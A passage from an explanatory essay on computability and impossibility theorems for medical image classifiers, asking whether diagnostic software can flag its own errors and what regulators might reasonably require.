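With two possible diagnoses, flagging errors and making the diagnosis are equally hard. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 lesions right. A flag catches 8 of its 10 errors and wrongly marks 2 of the 90 correct diagnoses, so the flag is right for 96 lesions. Reversing every marked diagnosis corrects 8 errors and creates 2, so the diagnoses are then also right for 96 lesions. The two figures always match, so a manufacturer that promised a flag with 99.9% accuracy for a yes-or-no diagnosis would in effect be promising a classifier with 99.9% accuracy.

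When there are more than two possible diagnoses, flagging a wrong one can be easier than finding the right one. If a system chooses among seven diagnoses and a perfect flag shows that "melanoma" is wrong, six possibilities remain, whereas knowing the true diagnosis is enough to tell whether the system's output is wrong. The theorem establishes the reverse for optimisation, where flagging errors can be harder than finding a solution.

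Other medical tasks have several correct answers. Two treatment plans can be equally good, two radiologists can draw slightly different but acceptable outlines of a tumour, and there are many ways to write a correct report. The theorems come closer to applying to software for these tasks, but someone would still have to prove that the task contains the kind of exact tie the argument depends on, and that doctors would care about the difference between such nearly equal plans.

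Lesions on which pathologists disagree pose a different difficulty, which would remain even if a computer could read infinitely many digits of every pixel value.

### Photographs have a finite number of digits

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) deals with classification directly, so it is the closest of these works to diagnosis. It considers inputs that are real numbers, with endless digits, and proves that an algorithm can classify them perfectly only if, for each class, some algorithm can confirm in finite time that an input belongs to it. This condition usually fails at the boundary. Suppose an image counts as "bright" if its average brightness is at least 0.5. A program receives only approximations of the input. When the average is exactly 0.5, the program may learn that the value is within 0.001 of 0.5, and then within 0.000001,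 but it can never rule out that the true average is slightly below 0.5.

They also prove that no algorithm can predict in general when an approximate classifier will fail on inputs of this kind. This result resembles the exit flag theorem, but it does not depend on problems having several correct answers.

The impossibility disappears for quantised inputs, such as digital photographs, whose values have a fixed number of digits. There are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a finite number with about 362,500 digits. In principle, an algorithm could therefore apply any rule for these images by looking up the answer in an enormous table.

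If the image determines the diagnosis, a program that flags every wrong diagnosis exists. Nobody can write it, because that would require knowing the correct diagnosis for every possible photograph. This lack of knowledge is a much more familiar problem than non-computability, and research can reduce it. If two patients have identical photographs and only one has melanoma, the image does not determine the diagnosis. No program can then be right about both patients, because the camera did not capture the difference between them.

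Quantisation also weakens the example behind the fixed-size theorem. In the table of stripes above, neighbouring examples differ by less than one brightness level from about the fifteenth onwards, so an 8-bit pixel could not represent many more. A pattern spread over thousands of pixels might have room for more stripes, but the paper does not construct one.

Boche and colleagues caution that no algorithm can correctly round every real number, because a true brightness may lie exactly between two levels. A guarantee for the digital image therefore does not automatically hold for the skin in front of the camera. In practice, the camera picks one of the two levels. If a classifier gave a different diagnosis for each, it would be unstable in the ordinary sense, which testers can check.

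The most alarming errors in medical imaging are also unlike these boundary cases. The optimisation proofs depend on inputs so close to a tie that no finite number of digits can separate them. The altered mole's score was far beyond the threshold, so the diagnosis would still have been wrong if the computer had used a thousand digits.

### Worst cases and real patients

An impossibility proof of this kind needs only one bad input for each program. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues show how to construct one from the program's own code. The input is a question, and if the code is in MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the code. A photograph of a mole, by contrast, doesn't contain the code of the classifier that reads it and is usually a much smaller file than that code. Bastounis and colleagues say that a system will typically fail on much shorter questions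 too, which may well be true, but the theorem does not specify which ones.

There is some evidence that failures are common in optimisation. *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* reports tests of two standard solvers on random problems, with 1,200 trials for each setting, counting a result as a success if it had two correct digits. For one common type of random number, the success rate of one of these solvers provably falls to zero as the problems grow. These results apply to particular solvers with particular settings, and random matrices are not much like photographs of skin.

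The same paper explains why these methods usually work. In many scientific uses, the problem includes a tolerance δ for noise in the measurements. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below δ/2, but a fast algorithm can guarantee an error of some fixed multiple of δ. The noise already causes errors of about that size, so the paper calls the barrier "perfectly acceptable" in this setting.

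The most telling example from Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić is Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, a 1611 claim about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof depended on more than 50,000 linear programs with inexact inputs. They prove that no algorithm can decide all problems of this type, but Hales's proof succeeded because none of the 50,000 was one of the impossible cases. Errors on skin images could similarly be hard to flag in theory but manageable in practice, or they could be worse, and only tests on skin images can show which.

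Higham notes that results like the fixed-size theorem rest on assumptions, so engineers can look for a way to break one of them. For the fixed-size theorem, that could mean letting the network grow with the data. For the exit flag, it means accepting "I don't know" as an answer. Clinics that refer uncertain cases to a doctor already do this, but they lack the proof that accompanies "I know" in Part V.

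Higham also argues that the law has to define its terms precisely. Both the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and British government policy set robustness as a goal, and he says there is "a well-defined sense" in which such goals are mathematically unachievable. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, requiring software to flag all its errors would mean requiring a perfect classifier. A regulator could instead require it to flag a stated share of errors while referring no more than a stated share of patients, on images from the clinics that will use it. No theorem described here rules that out, and a manufacturer could test whether its product complies.
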